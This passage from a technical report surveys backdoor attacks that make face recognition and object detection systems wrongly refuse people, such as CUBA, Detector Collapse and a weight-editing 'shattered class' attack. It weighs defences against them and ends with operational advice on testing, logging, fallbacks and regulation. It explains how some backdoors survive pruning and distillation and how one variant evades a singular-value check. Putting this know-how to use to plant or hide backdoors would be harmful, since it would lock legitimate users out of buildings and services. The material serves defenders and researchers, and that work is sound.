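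The assumption doesn't depend on a target, so fine-pruning could in principle remove a denial backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Wu and Zhang pruned 50% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network backdoored with CUBA. The attack success rate was still 64.05%, and clean accuracy fell to 76.68%. They also tried neural attention distillation, in which a second network guides the backdoored one as it retrains on a small set of clean pictures. After ten passes through those pictures, the attack success rate was 66.89% and clean accuracy was 77.34%.

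Any wrong answer counts as a success, so the error rate on clean pictures must be subtracted from these figures. The table shows the reported results after this subtraction.

| Treatment | Attack success | Errors on clean pictures | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.79% | 6.51% | 93.3 |
| Pruning 10% | 99.61% | 7.59% | 92.0 |
| Pruning 30% | 88.44% | 13.41% | 75.0 |
| Pruning 50% | 64.05% | 23.32% | 40.7 |
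| Pruning 70% | 48.98% | 65.22% | −16.2 |
| Pruning 90% | 17.48% | 74.72% | −57.2 |
| Distillation, 2 epochs | 81.39% | 6.39% | 75.0 |
| Distillation, 10 epochs | 66.89% | 22.66% | 44.2 |

Under that definition, the two negative differences would mean that the trigger helped a badly damaged classifier to recognise pictures, which makes little sense. Perhaps Wu and Zhang pruned a narrower variant of CUBA, in which only wrong answers within a chosen set of classes count. Either way, the figures for heavy pruning aren't evidence that the backdoor survived or disappeared.

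The results for two epochs of distillation are more encouraging than the summary in *CUBA* suggests. Attack success fell by about 18 points without reducing clean accuracy. With a backdoor that works 81% of the time, the system would still reject the victim on most tries, but if the tries were independent, it would reject her three times in a row only about 54% of the time.

Heavy pruning can do more harm than the backdoor. If a face-recognition door had 1,000 users, one of whom wore a trigger, and its error rates matched those from CIFAR-10, it would get about 66 people wrong before pruning, nearly all through ordinary errors. After 50% pruning, it would get about 234 wrong, and the trigger wearer would still fail 64% of the time. An operator worried about impostors might accept some lost accuracy, but when the aim is to prevent denial of service, each added error is itself a loss of service.

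Accuracy and attack success also fell together in two studies of recognising people. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, stronger pruning weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy for people who weren't its victims. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022) reports the same pattern on two datasets. Re-identification means finding the same person in pictures from different cameras, usually by comparing embeddings, so it is closer to open-set face matching than CIFAR-10 classification is. A separate detector missed 98.69% of the poisoned pictures in one dataset and 97.26% in the other.

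The parallel decline suggests that the backdoors share neurons with normal recognition. The full fine-pruning method might still work, because its fine-tuning step is meant to restore accuracy. Wu and Zhang probably skipped that step, since CUBA's clean accuracy fell as low as 25.28%.

### When a detector stops finding anything

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, built two backdoors that disable an object detector. The first makes it report many false objects, and the second makes it miss real ones. The researchers measured the damage by mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or puts its boxes in the wrong place. On pictures with the trigger, a clean YOLOv5 detector scored 32.6%. The first backdoor lowered this to 2.1% and the second to 8.5%.

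Fine-tuning the detector on clean pictures did little to repair it. Its score on triggered pictures stayed below 13%, about 20 points lower than the clean detector's. Zhang and colleagues explain that clean pictures contain too few of the trigger's features to correct the detector's response to it. Pruning on its own didn't restore the score either, and they too suspect that the backdoor shares neurons with normal detection. They don't report testing the two methods together.

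In some earlier attacks on detectors, the trigger has to be close to the object it affects, so a defender who sees a strange error can search the area around it. That search is unreliable against these two backdoors, because a trigger anywhere in the picture disrupts detection across the whole scene. If a face detector had such a backdoor, a poster bearing the trigger on the far wall could make it miss everyone at the gate, and examining the missed faces would not reveal the trigger.

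Zhang and colleagues tested only two kinds of defence, and they used everyday objects rather than faces. But their attacks are meant to stop a detector from working, so the results bear more directly on denial than most tests on faces do. Such large effects should also help a defender, because a camera that suddenly detects no objects, or hundreds of them, is easier to notice than one employee who can't get in.

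### A backdoor with no trigger to find

Most of these methods have nothing to detect or remove in the shattered-class backdoor, which scatters one person's embeddings. Neural Cleanse can't reconstruct a trigger, because the victim's own face activates the backdoor. SentiNet would find that her face influenced the result, but this is true for everybody. Removing stickers or adding noise won't help either. Zehavi and colleagues argue that existing defences don't seem to apply to their attack, but they base this on how the defences work and don't report testing them.

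They do offer a check of their own. The attack removes one direction from the extractor's output by changing its last weight matrix. If W is the original matrix and c the axis of the victim's cone, the new matrix is

W′ = (I − ccᵀ) W

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying W′ from the left by cᵀ gives zero, which means that a certain combination of its rows cancels out exactly. This would be very unlikely in an untouched matrix, because training is a noisy process.

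In the earlier three-dimensional example, the third row of the matrix would contain only zeros. In a real model, the missing direction is usually a mixture of all 512 coordinates, so no single row is all zeros. The defender therefore computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. One of them will be zero, apart from rounding error. Zehavi and colleagues found that the attack barely changed the distribution of the other singular values.

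The check needs no photographs and no knowledge of the victim. It doesn't distinguish denial backdoors from impersonation backdoors, because the merged-classes backdoor removes a direction in the same way. Some methods for compressing networks also remove dimensions, so a zero is a reason to ask the supplier what was done to the model, not proof of an attack.

An operator who had the original model might even be able to identify the victim from the missing direction. That direction is the axis of her cone in that model, so the operator could use the model to compute everyone's embeddings and see whose embeddings point along the missing direction. This follows from the geometry, but Zehavi and colleagues don't test it.

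A model with a full set of dimensions can still contain a backdoor, because Zehavi and colleagues also describe a variant of the attack that evades the check.

### Searching through hats and glasses

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, designed a method to find triggers that a person could wear. It starts much like Neural Cleanse, by computing a pattern that makes the network output a chosen label. It then searches pictures of sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches for the object most like the pattern, places that object on clean faces and counts how often the network outputs that label.

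The researchers trained 50 backdoored face classifiers, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The method's top five suggestions included an object of the right type and colour in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a simple search that tried every object in many positions. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection lowered these figures to 68% and 38%. When the trigger combined two accessories, the method succeeded only 20% of the time, and the simple search never succeeded.

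The collection contained only objects similar to the attacker's, such as a different model of red sunglasses, but the objects the method suggested still activated the single-accessory backdoors 94.4% of the time on average. A defender may therefore be able to identify the trigger without having the exact object. The result also suggests that a denial backdoor might refuse colleagues who wear similar glasses, which would make the cause easier to spot.

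The method was less reliable at deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all. On 10 clean and 10 backdoored networks, it reached a true positive rate of 94% with a false positive rate of 50%. The 94% is presumably an average, since a single run on ten backdoored networks can't give that figure. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, the method would flag about 50 clean networks for every backdoored one. Raj and colleagues suggest that some of these false alarms reveal accidental triggers, which an operator might want to know about anyway.

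All the backdoors in these tests made the system return a target name. The first stage searches label by label, so it should fail when there is no target, but the second could also work for backdoors that cause refusals. A defender could add each accessory to one picture in a pair and count how many people stop matching themselves. Masks and large sunglasses will cause misses on any system, so the defender would also have to test the same objects on a clean extractor. The simple search that tries every object doesn't need a target either, and it did fairly well with single accessories.

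### Asking other models to look at the picture

The defence in *From Detection to Correction* inspects the image rather than the network. It uses five vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, to check for stickers, unnatural make-up, inserted glasses and similar signs. If at least three models flag the image, the system treats it as poisoned.

The test used 100 pictures from each of two face collections, PubFig and LFW. The vote caught all 27 poisoned faces and wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures from PubFig (5.56%) and 1 of 83 from LFW (1.20%). With so few poisoned faces, this result only supports a miss rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. Two of the five individual models did slightly better than the vote on both collections, while another missed 3 of the 10 poisoned PubFig pictures and flagged nearly half of the clean ones.

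The vote doesn't depend on what the backdoor does, so it should work about as well for refusals as for impersonation when the triggers look the same. However, the models are asked about accessories that appear "digitally inserted or inconsistent", which doesn't describe a real lanyard around an employee's neck. For a shattered class, the input would be an ordinary picture of the victim, and the models should correctly find nothing wrong with it.

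Unlike STRIP, the method is designed to repair a suspicious picture so that a legitimate user can still get in. It adjusts the pixels step by step until a classifier gives the right name, with a reported success rate of 100%. This requires having the right name in advance, which is possible when cleaning correctly labelled training data. But at a door without badges, the name isn't available because the system must identify the person from the picture.

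If people carry badges, the system could use the name on the badge, but it would then adjust an impostor's picture to fit a stolen badge. The repair can change a pixel by up to 55% of its full range on PubFig and 66% on LFW, which could probably make a classifier accept almost any face under almost any name. The repair also relies on a classifier trained only on clean pictures, but the defender has no verified clean data under the stated threat model. An operator who had such a classifier could use it for recognition instead.

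Speed is another obstacle because the five models run on outside services, and *From Detection to Correction* acknowledges that these have delays and limits on requests. At a gate that times out after three seconds, a slow defence could itself cause refusals. The method seems better suited to checking training pictures, because nobody is waiting for the result.

### Cleaning the training data

Two older methods also search the training data. Activation clustering groups pictures by the network's internal responses to them, and spectral signatures look for outliers in those responses. Both are most useful when the poisoned pictures share one label. Suppose an attacker poisons 250 of 500,000 pictures of 5,000 people (invented numbers). If all 250 carry the same name, they will outnumber that person's 100 or so real pictures. If the attacker shuffles the names, most people will have no poisoned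 picture and few will have more than one, so no name will have a cluster. A search across the whole dataset might still find the poisoned pictures, because shuffled names made triggered faces gather in one region in Le Roux's experiments.

Le Roux and colleagues tested a defence that operates while an extractor is trained. Their study covers only impersonation, so it doesn't show whether the defence prevents refusals. If the defence stops the extractor from learning the trigger, it should prevent both impersonation and refusals. But a training-time defence can't stop a shattered class, because the attacker edits the weights after training.

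Certified defences offer a guarantee instead of searching for backdoors. One of them, RAB, trains several models and uses random noise to limit how much poisoned data can change an answer. In principle this should protect against refusals too, because the guarantee is that the answer stays the same, whatever the attacker's target. But *From Detection to Correction* reports an accuracy loss of 6% to 16%, even on simple datasets. As with heavy pruning, a door system that lost this much accuracy would turn away far more people than most denial backdoors do.

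### Comparing two models

*An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) tries to detect backdoored face recognition networks by how they differ from clean ones. No suitable benchmark existed, so the researchers trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored networks. Every backdoor let one chosen person pass as another in a closed-set classifier, so the tests don't show whether the method would detect backdoors that make a network refuse people equally well.

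The model-pairing method that Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues proposed in 2024 works with open-set extractors and seems the most promising for detecting backdoors that cause refusals. It passes the same face through two independently trained extractors, then uses a linear transformation to map one model's embedding into the other's space so that the two can be compared. If the embeddings differ greatly, one of the models may contain a backdoor.

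The researchers had impersonation in mind, but the comparison should also detect denial backdoors. A trigger that moves an employee's embedding away from her template in one model should cause a disagreement, whether the embedding ends up next to a colleague's or far from everyone's.

It should also work for a shattered class. If h is the part of an embedding that lies along the removed axis, the cosine between the original and the altered embedding is

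√(1 − h²)

This is 0.999 for a typical stranger, with h around 0.04, and 0.54 for the victim in the earlier example, with h at 0.84. Two real models would never agree perfectly, so the contrast would be weaker, but the victim should still stand out. She would trigger the check each time she tried to get in, so nobody would have to guess in advance whom the attacker had chosen.

Comparing two models can reveal a denial backdoor only if the second model does not have the same backdoor. Two copies of the same altered download would both reject the same legitimate user, so the comparison would show no disagreement. The comparison may also raise false alarms when a mask or poor light makes both embeddings unreliable, conditions that already cause trouble for legitimate users. An operator would need to measure how often two clean models disagree on such pictures before treating a disagreement as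 a sign of an attack.

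## How should a system be tested, run and repaired to withstand denial?

Because detection methods can miss a denial backdoor, an operator also has to monitor for wrongful refusals and give the people affected another way to gain access. Most of the measures for doing this are inferred from experiments on extractors and detectors and have not been tested as defences. The figures in the worked examples are invented.

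### The same people, with and without the accessory

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a new patterned lanyard affects how often the face recognition system at the office door refuses employees. Twenty employees each make ten attempts without the lanyard and ten with it, alternating in front of the same camera to keep the light and the faces the same. The system refuses 4 of the 200 attempts without the lanyard (2%) and 60 of the 200 with it (30%), an increase of 28 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error for that increase would be about 7 points.

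The lanyard causes refusals, but it may do so by reflecting light or covering the chin. To tell a backdoor from ordinary obstruction, testers need to run the same test on a clean reference model, ideally using recordings of the same attempts. The table shows two possible results.

| Model | Refused without the lanyard | Refused with the lanyard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 4 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 28 points |
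| Reference, if the lanyard obstructs | 4 of 200 | 56 of 200 | 26 points |
| Reference, if the lanyard is harmless | 4 of 200 | 8 of 200 | 2 points |

In the first case, obstruction explains nearly all of the effect, although a test of this size can't rule out a weak backdoor when the gap is only 2 points. In the second, 26 of the 28 points are specific to the model under test. That is a good reason to question the supplier, but it doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because a model trained on few images of lanyards might also do badly. A plain lanyard of the same size is an easy extra control. If the plain one causes 5 refusals and the patterned one 60, the problem is the pattern rather than the lanyard itself.

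The reference should come from another supplier and other training data, so that it is unlikely to share the backdoor.

An average failure rate of 30% also doesn't show whom the lanyard affects. If each of the 20 employees failed three times out of ten, only about 3% of them would stay locked out after three tries. But if six employees failed all ten times and the other 14 never failed, those six would stay locked out however often they tried. The tester should therefore report the results for each person.

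In the second case, the evidence is also weaker than 200 attempts suggest, because once somebody has failed twice, eight more failures by the same person add little information. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, uses to certify face and fingerprint checks, accounts for this by resampling. The laboratory draws test subjects at random, then draws attempts by each of them, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the refusal rate depends on who took part.

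The limit that a product has to meet is still an average. At the stricter levels for login devices, the laboratory tests at least 245 subjects, and the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for the false rejection rate must be below 5%. If the system refused nine of 245 people every time and nobody else, that upper end would come to between 4.5% and 4.9%, and the product would pass. (The smaller test, with 25 people and a limit of 7%, is less forgiving here. One person whom the system always refused would push the figure to 8%.)

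Published rates have the same weakness. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists one face check with a false rejection rate of 0.14%. That rate could mean that everyone fails about once in 700 attempts, or that about one person in 700 fails every time.

### People can be listed, triggers can't

An operator can test every enrolled person for a backdoor that responds to their own face, because the list of enrolled people is finite. After each enrolment, the operator takes three more pictures and compares them with the new template. In the shattered-class experiments, about 97% of a target's pairs failed to match. If the comparisons were independent, all three would fail about 91% of the time for a target, but only once in a million times for an employee with an ordinary refusal rate of 1%.

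The extra pictures should come from another day and another camera, since a victim's pictures may still match when the pose and lighting are the same. FIDO lets laboratories collect all their data in one visit, which would make it easy to take every picture under the same conditions. The operator also has to repeat the check after every model update, because an update can introduce a backdoor aimed at somebody who enrolled years ago.

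No such list exists for objects, so passing the lanyard test shows only that the system works with that lanyard in roughly that light. Testing 50 accessories in 20 colours, ten positions and five kinds of light would involve 50,000 conditions, or ten million attempts at 200 per condition. Those tests would still leave out every pair of accessories and any pattern that the attacker drew specially.

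The operator can at least test what it controls or expects to see, such as uniforms, safety goggles, headscarves, common glasses and the lamps above the gate. It can also test new items before issuing them to everyone. These tests won't find a trigger that an attacker brings in from outside, but they make an attacker less likely to succeed in delivering one through items the operator buys.

Operators can't rely on certification to measure false rejections in difficult conditions. Under FIDO Alliance's rules, laboratories don't necessarily test environments that may raise false rejections, which the rules describe as more of an inconvenience for the user. Test subjects must also be familiar with the product and motivated to succeed. The certified rate may therefore apply to practised users in good conditions, but not to a new user wearing goggles.

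### What a day's total hides

Suppose that employees make 10,000 genuine attempts a day and that the system refuses 2% of them. The operator should expect about 200 refusals, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If a backdoor makes the system refuse one employee five times in a day, total refusals rise from about 200 to about 205, which is roughly a third of a standard deviation and too little for anyone to notice. If this happened every day, the excess would take about a month to reach two standard deviations. Even that assumes the ordinary refusal rate stays constant to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and a week of rain could change it by more.

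Tracking refusals for each person gives a much stronger signal. If attempts are independent and 2% are refused, the chance that one person is refused five times in a row is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. At 10,000 attempts a day, such a run would occur by chance about once in 85 years.

Real attempts aren't independent, and some people fail more often than others. Suppose that the 10,000 attempts come from 5,000 employees and that 50 of them fail half the time, perhaps because their appearance has changed since they enrolled. The overall failure rate can still be 2% if everyone else fails about 1.5% of the time. But any five attempts in a row by one of the 50 have a 1 in 32 chance of all failing. The 50 make about 100 attempts a day, so the operator would see about three such runs every day. Guards would soon ignore an alarm that treated each run as a probable attack.

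It is better to compare each person's failures with her own history. Five failures in a row show that something has changed for an employee who failed only 3 of her last 300 attempts, but they are not unusual for one who failed 150 of 300. The date of the change can help identify the cause. A jump in failures on the day of a model update points to the model, while a jump on the day someone got new glasses points to the glasses, which may be acting as a trigger or just obstructing her face.

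However, her history won't help if the backdoor was there when she enrolled. A shattered class would cause refusals from the first day, so they would look normal for her. The operator therefore also needs a rule that doesn't depend on history, such as helping anyone who fails more than half of 20 attempts, whatever the cause. This would also help the 50 employees who have trouble for ordinary reasons.

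Counts of failed face checks can also miss people the system refuses. An employee who gives up on the camera and uses her badge and a code produces no more failed checks, so her record appears to improve. At a door without badges, a failed search isn't linked to a name. The operator can reduce both problems by also recording who uses the alternative to face recognition, and how often.

### What to record, and for how long

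For each refusal, the log should record the stage that refused, the score, the camera and the version of each model, because the word "refused" alone doesn't help anyone find the cause.

| Pattern in the log | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| No face found, for everyone at one gate since 9:10 | The lens, the lamps and anything new in the scene |
| Liveness failures, for one person at every gate | What she is wearing, then the liveness model |
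| No match, for one person at every gate since an update | The new extractor |
| Late answers, for everyone | The computer's load and the number of faces the detector reports |

The person at the door should see a less detailed message, because an impostor who knows which stage rejected them could use that to improve a mask.

Some products make such a log impossible. The FIDO Alliance warns that some vendors' software doesn't record a picture of an enrolled user unless it matches the user's template, which makes the false non-match rate look lower than it is. FIDO therefore requires laboratories to record every attempt, including those where the system captured no usable face, and to write down missed matches by hand if necessary. An operator could include the same requirement in a purchase contract.

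Keeping these records reduces people's privacy. A history of each person's attempts also reveals when she arrived and left. Notes on what she was wearing could reveal her religion or an illness, and pictures of failed attempts reveal even more. But without the picture, nobody can look for a trigger afterwards, as in the case of Uber's missing selfie.

NIST's current login guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 (Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2025), allow a system to reuse pictures from a face check only to update the template or, with the person's explicit consent, for research. The system must erase the pictures immediately afterwards. An archive of failed attempts doesn't fit easily into either use.

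One compromise is to keep only counts and scores for most attempts, store pictures of failed ones for perhaps two weeks, and keep those pictures longer if the person complains. The operator could also run a second model immediately and store both scores without the picture. The scores would show whether the models disagreed, but would not be enough to explain why.

### A second model helps against one attack and hurts against the other

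A second extractor from another supplier can let a person in when the first wrongly refuses her. The effect depends on how the system combines the two results. In the table, each extractor wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000 and wrongly refuses 1% of genuine users, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Strangers accepted | Genuine users refused | Victim of a denial backdoor in one model | Impostor with a backdoor in one model |
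|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model only | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Refused | Gets in |
| Either model may accept | 2 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Gets in 99% of the time | Gets in |
| Both models must accept | 1 in 100 million | 2% | Refused | Almost always stopped |

Accepting a person when either model does protects the victim of a denial backdoor, but an impostor could then get in by fooling either model. Requiring both models to accept makes it harder for an impostor to get in, but a backdoor in either model could then lock the victim out. A third option is to open the door when both accept and send the person to staff when they disagree. With these figures, staff would handle about 200 of 10,000 genuine attempts, which may be manageable at an office but not at a busy station.

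The real gain would be smaller, because bad light and masks can mislead both extractors at once. A second extractor also protects only one stage. Le Roux and colleagues found that a single backdoored model is enough to compromise a whole system for impersonation. The same holds for denial, since two good extractors can't help if the detector never finds the face. Full protection would also need a second detector and a second liveness check, and each would add computing time.

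The system should limit how long each transaction takes. FIDO recommends a maximum of 30 seconds, including any repeated tries, though a gate in a crowded hall will need a shorter limit. When the time is up, the system should send the person to the alternative instead of starting again.

Limiting the number of faces the system processes also helps. If a backdoored detector reported 400 false faces and each took 10 milliseconds to process, the real person might wait four seconds. The system could process only faces of a plausible size in the marked area in front of the gate. Choosing the faces with the highest detection scores would be worse, because the backdoor could give its false faces the highest scores.

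### Another way in, but not a weaker one

Loosening the threshold in response to complaints is unsafe after a shattered-class attack, because a threshold low enough to accept the victim half the time would also accept about half of all strangers.

Unlimited retries have a similar drawback. If the false match rate is one in 10,000 and tries are independent, strangers taking turns would have a 0.1% chance of getting in within ten tries, 1% within 100 and 63% within 10,000. The extra tries do little to help a victim who is still wearing the trigger.

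NIST lets a user fail five times in a row, or ten if the system has a liveness check that meets NIST's requirements. After that, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new try. After 50 failures, or 100 with the liveness check, the system must switch off face recognition for that user. A user who failed all 100 tries would spend at least 45 minutes waiting.

Such limits can make a denial attack last longer. If a lamp above the gate makes an employee fail the face check until the system disables it for her, she stays locked out even after somebody removes the lamp. NIST recognises a related problem, in which an attacker deliberately uses up another person's attempts, and allows extra measures against it. The limit should disable only the face check and leave the rest of the account open. Staff should be able to reset the limit after confirming the employee's identity.

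One reason designers usually favour a low false match rate, according to NIST, is that users can often deal with a false non-match by trying again or using another method. A denial backdoor can make retrying useless, so the other method has to work. It must also be as strong as the face check, or an attacker could provoke a refusal to reach a weaker method.

NIST's minimum requirements allow a rough comparison between a PIN and the camera. A PIN that unlocks a login device must have at least four characters, and the device may allow no more than ten wrong entries in a row. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a 0.1% chance of success, the same as ten tries by strangers at the camera. With six digits, which NIST recommends, the chance is 0.001%. But somebody can watch a PIN being typed, and many people choose obvious ones, so a door should require a badge as well as a PIN.

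The fallback must not depend on the part that failed. A guard who sees the same model's "no match" on a screen may repeat its mistake, so he should compare the person's face with the badge photo before he sees the score. The site also needs enough staff to handle referrals. If each takes two minutes, 200 refusals a day require almost seven hours of work, and a trigger in the scene could multiply the refusals within minutes.

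### Repairing the system without making it worse

When a system repeatedly refuses someone, staff will usually enroll her again. This helps if her template is old or blurred, but if the extractor has a shattered class backdoor for her face, the new template will fail like the old one.

Re-enrolment can also let other people in. Suppose a clerk re-enrols an employee who is unknowingly wearing a trigger. If the backdoor moves all wearers to the same region of the embedding space, her new template will lie there too. She can then get in while she wears the trigger, but so can anyone else who wears it and either borrows her badge or finds a door that needs no badge. The clerk has done what an insider does in an impersonation attack. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* notes that enrolling and updating pictures is common in practice, which makes the risk more plausible.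 Staff should ask people to take off removable accessories before re-enrolment. If someone wears a headscarf or needs glasses, staff should test the new template against other people wearing similar items.

Before changing anything, the operator should let the employee in by the alternative route and save the failed picture, the template, the log and a copy of each model. The operator can then repeat the comparison with a trusted earlier model, using that model's own template for her.

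If the earlier model accepts the picture and the current one rejects it, the update is the most likely cause. If both reject it, the cause may be the picture, the accessory or a backdoor that predates both models. If both accept the saved picture although the door rejected her, the fault is probably in the live system, perhaps a different model file or a delay. If several versions are stored, the operator can find the first one that rejects her and ask the supplier what changed.

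To return to an earlier model, the operator needs its file, its threshold, and either the old templates or the enrolment photos from which to remake them. Separately trained extractors place the same face at unrelated points, so the earlier model can't use templates made by the later one. Without the old templates or photos, the operator would have to photograph 5,000 employees again. Keeping them means storing more biometric data for longer, so the operator should set a date for deleting them once the new model has proved reliable.

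Returning to an earlier model may not remove the backdoor, which could have been there from the start and stayed dormant until somebody distributed the trigger. An operator with only one supplier may therefore have no safe model to return to and would have to rely on badges and staff until a replacement arrives. It makes sense to rehearse this before an attack.

Anyone the system refuses also needs a person to complain to, without having to log in by face. Whoever handles the complaint should be able to see the failed picture and the stage at which it was rejected, overrule the system, and undo any penalty that resulted. Support staff couldn't do this for the locked-out couriers. Complaints may also reveal a trigger that no test included, for example when three people describe the same new glasses.

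### What the rules require

NIST's current rules are stricter about false matches than about rejections of legitimate users. They require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, but only recommend a false non-match rate below 5%, and that recommendation doesn't apply to each group separately. They also require a fixed matching threshold, so an operator can't loosen it for a group that the system rejects too often.

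Under NIST's guidelines, users must always have an option that doesn't rely on biometrics, and a face check counts only when combined with a physical device such as a phone or card. They are written for US government agencies and cover access to online accounts, so they may not apply to an employer's door or a border gate.

The FIDO Alliance's false rejection rate is better suited to measuring denial. It includes transactions in which the system never captures a usable face, so a broken detector would raise it. An optional test requires a rate below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin tone groups. For remote identity checks, which compare a person's selfie with an identity document, the system must stop after five transactions. *Face Verification Resource Documentation*, published by the FIDO Alliance, lists version 4.1 of these requirements as the active one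 for such checks. Version 4.1 contains an inconsistency that matters to buyers. For two of the four levels for login devices, the summary table and the text give different limits on false acceptance, 1% in one and 0.01% in the other.

Neither set of tests is likely to expose a dormant backdoor, because both measure how a system handles strangers who make no special effort and attackers who hold up fake faces. FIDO also requires vendors to document their protection against injected pictures and video in remote identity checks. It notes that the false acceptance rate does not show buyers how well a system resists a dedicated attack.

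Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article, so an operator shouldn't assume that compliance is enough to make a system robust and secure. A buyer's lawyers should check the duties on poisoned training data in the article itself, not in a supplier's summary.

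Those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, changed the Act's timetable. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most obligations for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems used as safety components. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for stand-alone biometric systems. The high-risk classification depends on whether a system's intended purpose is on the Act's list, so using face recognition doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

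Until those dates, and for systems that the Act doesn't classify as high-risk, a buyer will have to rely largely on the contract. It could require the supplier to disclose where the training data and any pretrained models came from, announce every model change in advance, keep earlier versions available, and help investigate when the system suddenly starts refusing one person more often.
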